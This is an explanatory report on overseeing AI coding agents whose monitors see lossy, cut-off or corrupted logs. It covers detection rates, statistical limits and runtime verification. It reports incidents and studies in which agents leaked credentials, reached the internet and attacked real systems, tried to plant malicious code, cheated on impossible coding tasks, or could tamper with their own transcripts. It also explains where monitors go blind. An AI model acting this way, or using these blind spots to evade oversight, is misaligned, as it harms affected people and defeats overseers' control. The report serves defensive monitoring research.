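# Overseeing AI agents when the monitor has a noisy or incomplete view

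## Agents, monitors and the probability of staying safe

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop. It issues an instruction to a tool (a tool call), receives the result and uses that to choose its next call. Coding agents read and edit files, run programs and fetch material from the internet, often for hours with nobody watching. Companies that deploy them therefore add a monitor, which is a program, an AI model or a person that examines records of the agent's behaviour and raises alarms. The monitor rarely sees everything that happened. Logging software drops events or stores them incorrectly, transcripts are too long to read well, and somebody has to decide how many of them to read. Each of these problems lowers the chance of catching a harmful action in time. How much it lowers that chance, and what can still be guaranteed, depends on where the information is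 lost.

### One session, three versions

In a hypothetical session, a company asks a coding agent to find out why a nightly test has started to fail. The agent makes 200 tool calls. At call 41, while looking for a missing setting, it opens a credentials file that holds the password to the customer database, which the company allows. It uses the next 145 calls to edit and test. At call 187, it packs its debugging output into an archive and uploads it to a public file-sharing site so that it can link to it from a bug report. The archive contains the password. The upload breaks the company's rules because an agent that has read a credentials file may send data outside the company only if a person approves the upload, and nobody approved this one.

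The agent doesn't have to be malicious for this to happen. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, read out all of the computer's stored variables instead, and leaked live passwords. This is a single trade-press account and doesn't show how often such leaks happen, but the sequence of events is much the same.

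| | What the agent did | What the log kept | What reached the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call 41 | Opened the credentials file | The command and the file's name | A phrase in a summary: "checked the project's configuration" |
| Calls 42–186 | Edited code, ran tests | Commands and results | A summary up to call 150, full entries after it |
| Call 187 | Uploaded an archive containing the password | The web address and the archive's name | The same entry, in full |
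| Approval | None | No entry, because the log has no field for approvals | Nothing |

The agent's trajectory is everything it sees and does in one run, whether or not any software recorded it. The transcript is the recorded text of that trajectory and may be incomplete. The view is the part or version of the trajectory that reaches the monitor, in this case a summary of the first 150 calls followed by the last 50 in full. A violation is an action or series of actions that breaks a stated safety rule, and this one consists of two events and the absence of a third. Opening the file was allowed, and uploading an archive would have been allowed in a session without call 41. A monitor with the view in the table sees the upload but has no reason to connect it with a password.

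More logging would not automatically have helped. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of how developers produce and use such logs. Code placed around the model and its tools writes the entries. Depending on the logging system, they may record the inputs and results of each call, the timing, the agent's stated reasoning or the permissions in force. The survey concludes that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. The invented log has 200 entries and still lacks the one about approval. A model's internal workings are mostly out of reach as well. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) points out that an observer gets the model's outputs and a few internal signals, such as probabilities.

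Judging a monitor takes more than one session. Say the company runs 10,000 sessions in a month and 20 of them violate the upload rule. The monitor examines 8,000 sessions, so coverage, the share of agent activity that any monitor examines, is 80%. Those 8,000 include 16 of the 20 violations, and the monitor flags 12 of the 16. Its recall, the share of the violations it examines that it flags, is 75%. It also flags 80 of the 7,984 harmless sessions it examines, a false alarm rate of 1%. Human reviewers then have 92 alarms to check, and they correctly recognise 10 of the 12 real ones. The whole process finds 10 of the 20 violations, so the detection probability, the chance that a violation is examined, flagged and then recognised by a reviewer, is 50%.

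The gap between 75% and 50% is easy to hide. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, makes this complaint about the developer Anthropic. Anthropic has published how often its monitors flag test transcripts containing planted harmful actions, but not how many of those transcripts reach a human reviewer after later filtering. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of output they monitor, the share of test attacks that reviewers receive and escalate, and the delay before detection.

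### Four kinds of loss

Information about a trajectory can go astray in four ways: through wrong records, missing records, shortened records and unread records.

A wrong record is an entry that does not match what happened. For example, if a clock fault dates the upload before the opening of the credentials file, the session appears to comply with the rule. An agent may also be able to alter a transcript stored on the machine where it works. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) compared such transcripts with a signed record outside the agent's reach and concluded that a monitor reading the alterable copy is only as trustworthy as the agent. That part of the work used scripted agents, so it shows that tampering is possible but not how often it happens. When Ghosh put a real model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, in the same position for 40 runs, it never altered its transcript, though a true rate of up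 to about 9% is compatible with that result.

Missing records are harder to notice, because the remaining entries may all be accurate. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded two views of 4,047 agent sessions. The application view consisted of the user's request, the list of available tools and the transcript. The kernel view was an operating system trace of the files that programs opened and the network connections they made. In one class of credential leak, the transcript shows neither the reading of the credentials nor the leak itself. Detectors were scored on the chance that they would rank a random attack above a random harmless session, so guessing scores 0.5. For this class, ten detectors averaged 0.586 from the application view and 0.976 from the kernel view. The application view scored higher for an attack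 whose whole effect lies in the text, at 0.906 compared with 0.703 for the kernel view.

A sound rule can also fail when the record lacks the events it checks for. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo through a program that checks formal rules. AgentDojo is a public test set in which attackers plant instructions in material that the agent reads. Like the upload rule, each of the five rules requires an approval before a risky action of a given type. The program flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks, a recall of 70.1%, and 36 of 123 harmless runs, a false alarm rate of 29.3%. None of the runs contains an approval, because the test set has no turn in which the user could grant one. The rules therefore flagged every action of a risky type, as a list of keywords would have. On the banking tasks,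 the records did contain earlier payees, and a rule against transfers to unknown payees did better than a rule against unapproved transfers. False alarms fell from 44% to 24%, though on only 25 harmless runs, while recall fell from 79.2% to 70.0%.

A record can be shortened by summarizing it, cutting off long outputs or passing on only the latest part of a session, but the omitted information still exists somewhere. In the invented session, the summary left out the credentials file, but a reviewer who suspected a problem could find it by looking up call 41 in the transcript. No reviewer could look up an approval that the log had no field for. An AI monitor that receives the full text but has lost track of call 41 by the time it reaches call 187 is in much the same position as one that received the summary.

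Finally, a correct and complete transcript is useless if no monitor reads it. In July 2026 Anthropic searched its records for cases in which its Claude models had reached the open internet from cybersecurity tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs, according to Fortune (2026), and found three incidents in which a model had gone on to compromise real systems. The earliest occurred in April, at least twelve weeks before the review began on 23 July. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that for evaluations it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the fact.

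### Blocking and offline monitoring

Some monitors check an action before it runs and can block it. After the July incidents, Anthropic built one for its test environments. It uses a classifier, a model that sorts actions into categories, to look for attempts to break out of the environment or unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, the monitor blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. Offline monitoring is the review of transcripts after the agent has acted.

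In the invented session, a blocking monitor would have had to decide within moments at call 187, based on the first 186 calls and the proposed upload. If it refuses a harmless upload, it interrupts legitimate work. Kekatos and colleagues consider their 29.3% false alarm rate too high for blocking but suitable for picking out runs for human review. An offline monitor has time to read the whole session, but by then the password is on a public site. The company can only delete the archive and change the password, preferably before a stranger has used it. That may be enough in this case, but other violations, such as deleting the only copy of a database, cannot be reversed.

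An alarm can also come too late, even if staff respond to it quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times with internet access. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving a test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but agents in 10 of the runs had already taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, starting on 25 July. AISI judges that general security monitoring picked up the traffic after the fact, and that monitoring built to watch the exercise as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. In the most serious case, an agent tried to place malicious code in a public software project, and the project's human maintainer stopped it by refusing the code.

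### The safety probability for one opportunity

Detection and timely action are therefore separate quantities, and a measure of safety needs both. Call a session in which the agent could break the rule an opportunity. Let q be the chance that the agent attempts a violation, d the detection probability, and a the chance that detection leads to action in time, whether that means blocking the violation or reversing it before it does harm. The safety probability is the chance that the session ends with no violation that was not stopped or reversed in time:

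S = 1 − q(1 − d·a)

The formula follows from how a session can fail. A session ends badly only if the agent attempts a violation, which has probability q, and the monitoring then fails. Monitoring fails if nobody detects the violation (probability 1 − d) or somebody detects it too late (probability d(1 − a)). These probabilities sum to 1 − d·a. The formula does not assume that detection and timely action are independent, because a refers only to detected violations.

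In the company's month, q is 20 in 10,000, or 0.002, and d is 0.5. Suppose the monitoring is offline and that in 4 of the 10 detected cases staff change the password before anyone uses it, so that a is 0.4. Then

S = 1 − 0.002 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 1 − 0.002 × 0.8 = 0.9984.

With no monitoring at all, S would be 0.998. Both values look reassuring mainly because attempts are rare, so counting failures is more informative. The monitor, with 75% recall, reduces unstopped violations from 20 a month to 16, a fall of one fifth. Raising recall to 100%, with everything else unchanged, would increase d to about 0.67 and still leave about 15 unstopped violations a month. Keeping recall at 75% but doubling a to 0.8, by reviewing alarms sooner, would reduce the number to 12.

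Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded attacks, which gives measured counterparts to d and a. Their program raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful attacks and at that call in another 17.7%, for a total of 70.1%. A monitor that can refuse the call could still stop the attacks in the 17.7%, but one that needs even one more step to respond could not, so its a would be about 0.75 at best. Because the researchers replayed old runs rather than putting the monitor in charge of a live agent, these figures show when a warning was available but not whether acting on it would have worked.

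The formula treats q as fixed, but monitoring may change it. Ghosh gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 a set of 60 coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, and the model cheated on 22. When Ghosh added the sentence "This session is recorded." to its instructions, it cheated on 6. A plain instruction not to cheat in that particular way reduced the number to 1, which makes it doubtful that the model was responding to the prospect of being caught.

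Other fields have precedents for estimating these quantities from partial records. Runtime verification, as presented in Bollig's *Runtime Verification* (2026), checks a running system against a formal rule one observed step at a time. Its theory establishes what a monitor with a partial view can conclude and when it must leave the verdict open. Statistical model checking uses many sampled runs to estimate, with a stated margin of error, the probability that a system obeys such a rule. In audit sampling, which comes from accounting, an auditor examines a random selection of records and uses the errors found to calculate how high the error rate could plausibly be among all the records.

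## The limit that lost information sets on any monitor

In the invented session, the monitor saw an upload and, much earlier, the phrase "checked the project's configuration". Many harmless sessions would produce the same view. No monitor, however capable, could flag this session and clear those, because their views are identical. Most lost information does less damage, making harmful and harmless runs look more alike but not identical. An exact statistical measure of this similarity sets the limit on how well any monitor that relies on the view can tell them apart.

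### Recall against false alarms

A monitor tests whether each run is harmless or contains a violation. P₀(v) is the share of harmless runs that produce the view v, and P₁(v) is the share of runs with a violation that produce it. A monitor can be described by the set of views that trigger its alarm. Its recall is the sum of P₁ over that set, and its false alarm rate is the sum of P₀. Adding a view to the set can raise recall and the false alarm rate but cannot lower either, so higher recall usually means more false alarms.

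The standard treatment of this trade-off is Neyman and Pearson's 1933 paper *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, which compares the two possible errors to convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one. They thought mathematics could be used to control both risks but not to decide which mattered more. Their method is to fix the acceptable false alarm rate and find the rule with the highest recall at that rate. That rule flags views in descending order of their likelihood ratio, P₁(v)/P₀(v), until it reaches the false alarm limit. Flagging a view adds P₀(v) to the false alarm rate and P₁(v) to recall, so the views with the highest ratios add the most recall for a given increase in false alarms. If flagging every run that produces the next view would exceed the limit, the monitor flags a random fraction of those runs.

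Suppose the logging software writes a warning marker whenever an agent opens a file that seems to contain credentials, and the monitor sees only that marker. The marker appears in 90% of violations and 10% of harmless runs, a likelihood ratio of 9. A monitor that flags every marked run has 90% recall and a 10% false alarm rate. If the reviewers can handle a false alarm rate of only 1%, the monitor can flag at most one marked run in ten, and recall falls to 9%.

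### The largest possible gap

Guessing at random gives a monitor equal recall and false alarm rates, so the gap between the two is a natural measure of what the view is worth. Each flagged view adds P₁(v) − P₀(v) to the gap. The gap is therefore largest when the monitor flags every view that is more common among violations and no others. Its size is the total variation distance between the two distributions:

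TV(P₀, P₁) = max over sets A of [P₁(A) − P₀(A)] = ½ Σ |P₁(v) − P₀(v)|

The sum is halved because it counts the same difference twice. Both distributions sum to 1, so the views that are more common among violations differ by the same total as the views that are less common. The distance is 0 if harmful and harmless runs produce each view equally often, and 1 if they have no view in common. Any monitor's recall is at most its false alarm rate plus this distance. For the marker, the distance is 0.80.

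*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tests monitors on cases where the distance is known exactly. A user asks an assistant for a personal detail such as a delivery address, and in the harmful cases the answer comes from another customer's record. When the leaked value was an equally plausible address, the distance was 0, and no monitor could score above 50% for balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless cases left unflagged). Nine language models acting as monitors scored about 50%. When the leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of an address, the distance was 1. A 20-line program scored 100% on these cases, but the language models averaged 60.9%. Adding one sentence that asked whether the value was of the right type raised the average from 58.9% to 83.8% for the seven models tested with and without it. The added sentence made no difference at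 distance 0. The newest models in the test were of the generation of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Current models may use more of the evidence, but they could not beat 50% at distance 0 either.

A high score proves that the evidence is present, since no monitor can exceed the limit, but a low score doesn't prove that it is missing. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had the coding agent Codex write programs to play the arcade game Seaquest, along with checks to detect failures. When the researchers changed the game, the checks caught 48% of the resulting failures and raised alarms in 23% of the cases where a program still worked, a gap of 25 points. A simple rule, which raised an alarm when a program's successes fell below half their usual number, caught 93% of the failures and raised alarms in 11% of the working cases, a gap of 82 points. Apart from sampling error,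 the execution records must therefore contain enough information for a gap of at least 82 points, more than three times what Codex's checks achieved.

### Why a degraded copy cannot help an ideal monitor

Somebody who doesn't know whether a run was harmful can still degrade its record, for example by deleting entries at random, shortening the text or rounding the times. Statisticians call the result a garbling of the original. Let K(v, w) be the probability that the full view v turns into the degraded view w, and suppose a monitor that reads w raises an alarm with probability h(w). A monitor with the full view could degrade its own copy in the same way and then apply the same rule. It would raise an alarm with probability

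g(v) = Σ K(v, w) h(w), summed over all w,

and have exactly the same recall and false alarm rate. Any result that is possible with the degraded copy is therefore possible with the original, and the largest gap cannot grow:

TV(P₀K, P₁K) ≤ TV(P₀, P₁)

P₀K and P₁K are the distributions of the degraded views. This is the data-processing inequality for total variation. It describes ideal monitors, but real AI monitors sometimes do worse when given more text.

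Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, generalized the comparison by calling one source of information more informative than another if it allows results at least as good for every decision, however the outcomes are valued. The simulation argument shows that an original is at least as informative as its garbling. Blackwell also proved the converse for two hypotheses: if one view is at least as good for every decision, the other is equivalent to a garbled copy of it. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) added that, with two hypotheses, the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error, so to rank two logs, it is enough to compare the best recall that each allows at every false alarm rate.

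Often neither log is better at every rate. In King and colleagues' comparison, operating system traces were better for one kind of attack and transcripts for another. An ideal monitor does at least as well with both as with either alone, since it can ignore one.

Several kinds of violation complicate the ranking further. *Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) compares two audits of an AI agent, here called sharp and blunt, each of which returns a high or a low result. Both return "high" for 50% of honest runs. The sharp audit returns "high" for 80% of one kind of violation and 20% of the other, and the blunt audit for 60% and 27%. The sharp audit is better at separating either kind of violation from honest runs. But if the two kinds are equally common, it returns "high" for 50% of all violations, the same as for honest runs, so a single result is useless for deciding whether to restrict the agent.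 The blunt audit returns "high" for 43% of all violations, so its result is slightly useful. A monitor that does well on each kind of violation can therefore still fail on the mixture that occurs in practice.

### Lost markers and flipped markers

Now suppose that the log loses 30% of its records at random and that the monitor can see which ones are missing. The monitor then sees the marker in 0.7 × 90% = 63% of violations and 7% of harmless runs. In the remaining runs, it sees either a record with no marker or a blank where the record should be. Blanks occur in 30% of runs in both groups, so they add nothing to the gap, which falls to 0.56.

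Suppose instead that no record disappears, but a fault flips the marker in 10% of them, removing it where it was present and adding it where it was absent. The marker now appears in 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82% of violations and in 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18% of harmless runs, so the gap is 0.64.

| | Full records | 30% lost | 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations with a visible marker | 90% | 63% | 82% |
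| Harmless runs with a visible marker | 10% | 7% | 18% |
| Largest gap between recall and false alarm rate | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Likelihood ratio of the marker | 9 | 9 | 4.6 |
| Best recall at a 1% false alarm rate | 9% | 9% | 4.6% |

Losing a share x of the records multiplies the gap by 1 − x, while flipping the same share multiplies it by 1 − 2x. Flipping a record shrinks the gap twice as much as losing it because a flip replaces a piece of evidence with its opposite. Flipping half the records reduces the gap to zero, even though the log looks complete.

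The difference between losing markers and flipping them matters most when the limit on false alarms is low. At a 1% limit, the monitor could flag only one marked run in ten even before any markers were lost. Loss removes markers from violations and harmless runs in the same proportion, so a surviving marker is as strong a sign of a violation as before. The monitor now flags one visible marker in seven, and recall stays at 9%. Flipping puts false markers on 9% of harmless runs, as many as have genuine ones. The monitor can't distinguish false markers from genuine ones, so the false ones use up half of the false alarms it is allowed.

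The difference between losing records and flipping them is greater for evidence that harmless runs never produce. If the marker appeared in 90% of violations and no harmless runs, a monitor that lost 30% of records could still catch 63% of violations with no false alarms. Flipping 10% of records would put the marker on one harmless run in ten, and the monitor would catch 8.2% of violations at a 1% false alarm rate.

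Lost information weakens the monitor mainly at higher recall. Flagging every run with a visible marker catches 63% of violations at a false alarm rate of 7%. The next best runs to flag are those with blanks, but flagging them adds a percentage point to the false alarm rate for each point of recall gained, which is no better than picking runs at random. Reaching 90% recall requires a false alarm rate of 34%, compared with 10% for full records and 54% for flipped records. The flipped log allows higher recall than the log with blanks only at false alarm rates between about 16% and 28%, so neither log is a garbling of the other.

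If the log doesn't show which records are missing, the monitor can't tell a missing record from one without a marker. The largest gap between recall and the false-alarm rate is still 0.56, but beyond 63% recall, each additional percentage point of false alarms adds only 0.4 points of recall.

### Why most alarms are false

These rates alone don't give the chance that a flagged run is a violation, which also depends on how common violations are. The odds that a flagged run is a violation equal the odds before the alarm multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. A monitor can update these odds by repeating the calculation as new events arrive.

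At the company in the invented example, 20 in 10,000 sessions contain a violation, or odds of 1 to 499. A marker raises the odds to 9 to 499, so only 1.8% of marked sessions contain a violation. Random loss doesn't change that figure, but flipping halves it to 0.9%. Even the company's monitor raised 80 false alarms and only 12 correct ones.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that looks for break-ins to computer networks. Its example is a site with a few dozen users that produces a million log records a day. Grouped in tens, these make 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions. With perfect recall and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, 66% of alarms are real. Cutting recall to 70% reduces that only to 58%. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, about 2% of alarms are real even if recall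 is perfect. The frequencies are assumptions, but the calculation shows why the false alarm rate matters so much when violations are rare, since it can be wrong by a factor of a thousand while recall can't exceed 100%. The paper also cites research on power stations and other plants suggesting that operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

A weak alarm may still be worth checking if missing a violation does enough harm. Checking the company marker's alarms breaks even when catching a violation is worth 499/9, or about 55, times as much as avoiding a needless review. With flipped records, the ratio rises to about 110. Balanced accuracy doesn't reflect this because it gives harmful and harmless runs equal weight, as if half of all sessions were violations.

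### Several independent signals

More evidence about the same run can restore much of what a faulty log loses. Suppose each run has two possible markers, each appearing in 90% of violations and 10% of harmless runs, independently of the other within each group. Both appear in 81% of violations and 1% of harmless runs. Likelihood ratios of independent signals multiply, so the pair has a ratio of 81, and recall at a 1% false alarm rate rises from 9% with one marker to 81% with both. The following figures give the best recall at that rate when faults also affect each marker independently.

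| Number of markers | Full records | 30% lost | 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 81% | 44% | 21% |
| 4 | 95% | 80% | 64% |

Four markers from either faulty log are far better than a single marker from a perfect one. With two or more markers, loss does reduce detection at this budget, because the monitor needs to see several markers together. Flipping is still more harmful, although it leaves the larger total variation for a single marker. Total variation is a poor guide to how evidence adds up. As Pensia, Jog and Loh (2022) explain, the number of independent observations that a test needs depends instead on the Hellinger distance. That number is roughly proportional to one divided by the squared distance, 1 − Σ √(P₀(v)P₁(v)), which is 0.40 for full records, 0.28 with loss and 0.23 with flipping. A monitor therefore needs roughly 1.4 times as many markers to make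 up for loss and 1.7 times as many for flipping.

These gains depend on the markers being independent, since a second marker that repeats the first adds nothing. If all the markers pass through one logging service that fails in 30% of sessions, they disappear together, and recall at a 1% false alarm rate cannot exceed about 71%, however many markers there are. With four markers, recall is 67%, compared with 80% when each marker fails independently.

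### Unknown distributions

The limit assumes that P₀ and P₁ are known and that the monitor applies the ideal rule to them. In practice, somebody has to estimate both from examples, and violations are scarce. If the company finds the marker in 18 of 20 violations, its estimate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%.

Harmless runs are plentiful but varied. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) describes the same difficulty in detecting AI-written essays, because a developer can generate as much AI text as needed but human writing has no single known distribution. A company's engineers may likewise differ so much that a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate overall flags far more than 1% of the sessions of a team that handles credentials every day.

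A test designed to have a distance of 0 may still have a larger one. In an earlier version of Xu's test, people wrote the pairs of correct and leaked values by hand, and two leading AI models judged the correct and leaked values impossible to tell apart in all 40 sets. Xu then found that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. A monitor could have beaten chance by flagging large values, without identifying whose data they were.

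The marker example also assumes that records disappear equally often from harmful and harmless runs. If large uploads tend to crash the logging software, and violations involve more of them, a blank is itself evidence of a violation. For example, if blanks occurred in 40% of violations and 30% of harmless runs, a blank would have a likelihood ratio of 1.33, and a monitor that treated it as neutral would discard useful evidence.

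## Judging a log with missing or cut-off events

The total variation limit depends on how often harmful and harmless runs produce each view, and companies rarely know those frequencies. Runtime verification doesn't need them. The monitor works out which sequences of events could have produced its view, and it gives a verdict only if that verdict is correct for all of them; otherwise it returns "unknown".

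### Turning a rule into an automaton

Under a slightly simpler version of the upload rule, an agent that has read credentials may not upload anything outside the company until a person has given approval. A program can check this with three states: clear, restricted and violated. A session starts clear, becomes restricted when the agent reads credentials, and becomes clear again when a person gives approval. An upload leaves a clear session clear but makes a restricted session violated, and a violated session stays violated. All other events leave the state unchanged. A program like this, with a fixed list of states and a fixed response to each event, is a finite automaton. It stores only its current state, so it needs no more memory for a session of 200 calls than for a session of two.

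*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) gives the standard verdicts for a system that is still running. The monitor returns "satisfied" if every possible continuation obeys the rule, "violated" if every continuation breaks it, and "unknown" otherwise. Software can build such a monitor from a rule written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time. It builds one automaton for the sequences that can still satisfy the rule and another for those that can still break it, then runs both until one of them is ruled out. A session can break the upload rule at any call, but the monitor can't return "satisfied" until the session ends, because a forbidden upload might still come.

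Developers already apply temporal rules to agents. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a checker that sits between an agent and its tools and blocks calls that come too early. *AgentLTL* (2026) checks finished runs against the same rules it enforces on live ones.

The automaton is exact, but software first has to sort raw log entries into events such as "read" and "upload", and that sorting can be wrong. In their AgentDojo study, Kekatos and colleagues sorted by keyword and put 47 of 54 tool names in exactly the right categories. Across four different sortings, recall ranged from 69% to 80% and the false alarm rate from 26% to 44%. All the guarantees below assume correct sorting.

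### Tracking every possible state

When part of the log is missing, the monitor keeps a set of every state the session could be in, given the surviving entries, instead of a single state. The table applies this to three finished sessions. A gap in the table means an unknown number of missing events of any type.

| Log | Possible final states | Verdict | Verdict if a complete approval log shows no approvals |
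|---|---|---|---|
| Read, upload | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Read, gap, upload | Clear or violated | Unknown | Violated |
| Gap, upload | Clear or violated | Unknown | Unknown |

If the log shows "read, gap, upload", the session is restricted when the gap begins. The gap may contain nothing relevant, an approval or another upload, so afterwards the session could be restricted, clear or already violated. The recorded upload changes "restricted" to "violated" but doesn't change "clear", so the session ends as either violated or clear. If a separate approval log has no entries, that rules out an approval, and the session must be violated. If the log shows only "gap, upload", the empty approval log isn't enough to establish a violation, because the agent may never have read any credentials. The monitor would also need a complete record of file access.

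An empty approval log shows that nobody approved anything only if the approval service was working. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires each source of records to regularly report the number of its latest entry and the time up to which that number is final. If the monitor has every entry up to that number and none is an approval, it can conclude that nobody had approved anything by that time.

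Standard monitors treat an event with no record as an event that didn't happen. Ferrando and Malvone replace each fact in the log with two signals, "known to be true" and "known to be false", so that a missing record triggers neither.

Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, a test set in which agents must ask customers before changing a booking or an order. In 1,039 of them, the customer gave explicit permission before the change. That permission appears only in the conversation, because none of the 26 tools records approvals. A monitor that read only the tool calls and treated a missing approval record as a refusal would wrongly flag all 1,039 changes as unapproved.

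### Losing the start, the middle or the end

After a gap at the start or in the middle of a log, the session could be in any of the three states. No later event undoes a violation, so "violated" remains a possible state and the monitor can no longer certify the whole session. It can still catch a later violation. In the invented session from the start of this report, losing calls 1 to 40 would not change the verdict, because the log would still show the credentials being opened at call 41 and the upload at call 187. Losing call 41 as well would change the verdict to "unknown".

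Losing the end of a log is more dangerous. If only the entries from call 187 onwards are missing, the remaining log looks like a session that read credentials and then stopped without uploading anything. Numbering the entries exposes a missing start, because the log doesn't begin with 1, and a missing middle, because the numbers jump. It doesn't expose a missing end unless the source separately reports its last number.

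Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues tested the monitoring system of a swarm of four surveillance robots whose missions a language model plans. They deliberately dropped one robot's last event in one run and jammed a robot in another. When the robots sent every event but no summary of what they had sent, the monitor wrongly reported a clean record in 25 of 72 checks. Adding a short summary with the latest event number and a signal that the robot was still active eliminated these errors. It increased traffic by only 7%, from 340 to 364 bytes per robot per reporting period.

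Log entries have to get their sequence numbers from the source that produces them. If a collecting service numbers entries as they arrive and is then destroyed along with some it hasn't passed on, its replacement starts a new sequence and no gap appears. In the robot tests, this kind of loss went undetected for the remaining 22 time steps of the mission. When the robots numbered their own entries, it went undetected for only 7 steps. To eliminate that delay in detection, the monitor had to limit each verdict to the period for which every robot had confirmed its records, which put verdicts about four steps behind events.

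The monitor also needs to know which sources should be reporting. A silent robot may have left the mission or lost its connection. Treating silence as departure produced 24 false all-clears. Treating it as a lost connection left 27 checks unresolved, though a record of the departure would have settled them. Recording arrivals and departures as numbered events solved both problems. The same difficulty arises when agents start helper agents, because a helper with no log entries may have finished or may be working unobserved.

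### When the monitor can infer a hidden event

Some violations leave no log entry of their own, so the monitor has to infer them from what follows. A system is diagnosable with delay D if, D steps after any error, every run that fits what the monitor has seen contains an error. Bollig illustrates this with systems that produce ordinary entries until a hidden error occurs.

| What the log shows once the error has occurred | When the monitor can infer the error |
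|---|---|
| One more ordinary entry, then only warnings | Within two steps |
| Only ordinary entries | Never |
| Any finite number of ordinary entries, then only warnings | Eventually, but with no limit on the delay |

If an agent leaks a password through a channel with no log, the company may find out only when a stranger logs in with it. That could reliably happen the next day, never happen, or happen at some unpredictable time. A guarantee that the leak will eventually be detected is weak if the delay has no limit, because it doesn't ensure that anyone can act in time.

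A system fails the test for delay D if two runs can look identical until D steps after an error in one of them, while the other still has none. Given a finite model of the system, a program can search for such a pair efficiently. A company could therefore test a log design before deploying an agent. But nobody has an exact model of what a language model will do, so a cautious test would have to allow any sequence of tool calls. The monitor could then infer a hidden event only from traces that the tools or the operating system are certain to leave.

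Splitting records between monitors can make an error impossible to infer. In another of Bollig's examples, each run begins with an entry in one log, an entry in a second log, or a hidden error that appears in neither. A monitor with both logs would recognise the error immediately because both would be blank. If each monitor has only one log, a blank could also mean that the entry is in the other log, so neither monitor can ever raise a justified alarm.

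Opacity is the counterpart of diagnosability. An event is opaque if the observer can never establish that it happened, because every run with the event looks the same as some run without it. In the table, the error followed only by ordinary entries is opaque. Opacity is sometimes desirable. Bollig's example is hiding whether someone opened a confidential file. Hiding this would also remove half of the evidence for a breach of the upload rule.

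### Monitors built for faulty logs

Tracking sets of states also works for faults other than plain gaps. Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer (2020), in *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams*, describe a fault by listing, for each entry the monitor might receive, the sequences of events it could stand for. If the logging software drops entries but records how many, the entry "2" stands for any two events. If it drops entries silently, any number of missing events may precede each surviving entry. An entry with an unreadable type stands for any single event. If neighbouring entries may have changed places, "upload, read" may stand for "read, upload". For each entry it receives, the monitor applies every listed sequence to every state in its set.

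Kushwaha and colleagues call a monitor complete if it flags a log only when every sequence that could have produced it is a violation, so it never raises a false alarm. A complete monitor is optimal if it flags every log that any other complete monitor could flag. They prove that a monitor that tracks all possible states is both complete and optimal. The opposite design flags every log that might hide a violation, so it misses none but raises false alarms. If only the second design flags a session, the log fits both a violation and acceptable behavior, and the verdict is "unknown".

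These guarantees require a complete list of what may have gone wrong with the log. If every log entry might be false, each could stand for any event, and the monitor would return "unknown" for almost every session. Undetectable false entries are therefore even more damaging here than in the statistical calculations, where a log with 10% of its markers flipped was still useful.

Kushwaha and colleagues tested optimal monitors in simulation on 26 rules for using software components correctly. They generated random sequences of events and switched off monitoring at random, recording only how many events were lost. For sequences of 5 to 10 events, the results were:

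| Chance of switching off at each event | Average number of events then lost | Share of violations caught, depending on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 3 | 60–95% |
| 30% | About 6 | 15–71% |

None of the monitors raised a false alarm. The wide ranges show that the form of the rule matters as much as the amount of loss. Complicated rules can require tracking many sets, up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ for a rule with n states. That is only 4 for the upload rule and 128 for a rule with eight states, about the size of most rules in the literature.

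Rules about amounts and times need a further technique. Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information*, use the example of a running total that returns to zero at each reset. They assume that the monitor can detect when a gap begins and ends. During the gap, the total is unknown. After the gap, the monitor can detect when the total changes but can't determine its value until the next reset. Their method replaces each basic operation in the calculation with a version that accepts gaps and passes them on to the next operation. Four of their eight test calculations were as precise as the surviving data allowed. In three of the others, the remaining ambiguity was more than twice the unavoidable minimum. The method made the chains of operations 16 to 34 times longer.

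Agent logs often lack the data needed to check whether an agent followed a rule. For example, a company might require consent less than 24 hours old before an agent exports data, which can't be checked without timestamps. Kekatos and colleagues found no real timestamps in any of the three agent test sets they audited. They propose recording twelve fields for each event, including the time, the recipient, an approval number, a session number and the state of the system before and after. Software can record all of these with little overhead when an agent calls a tool.

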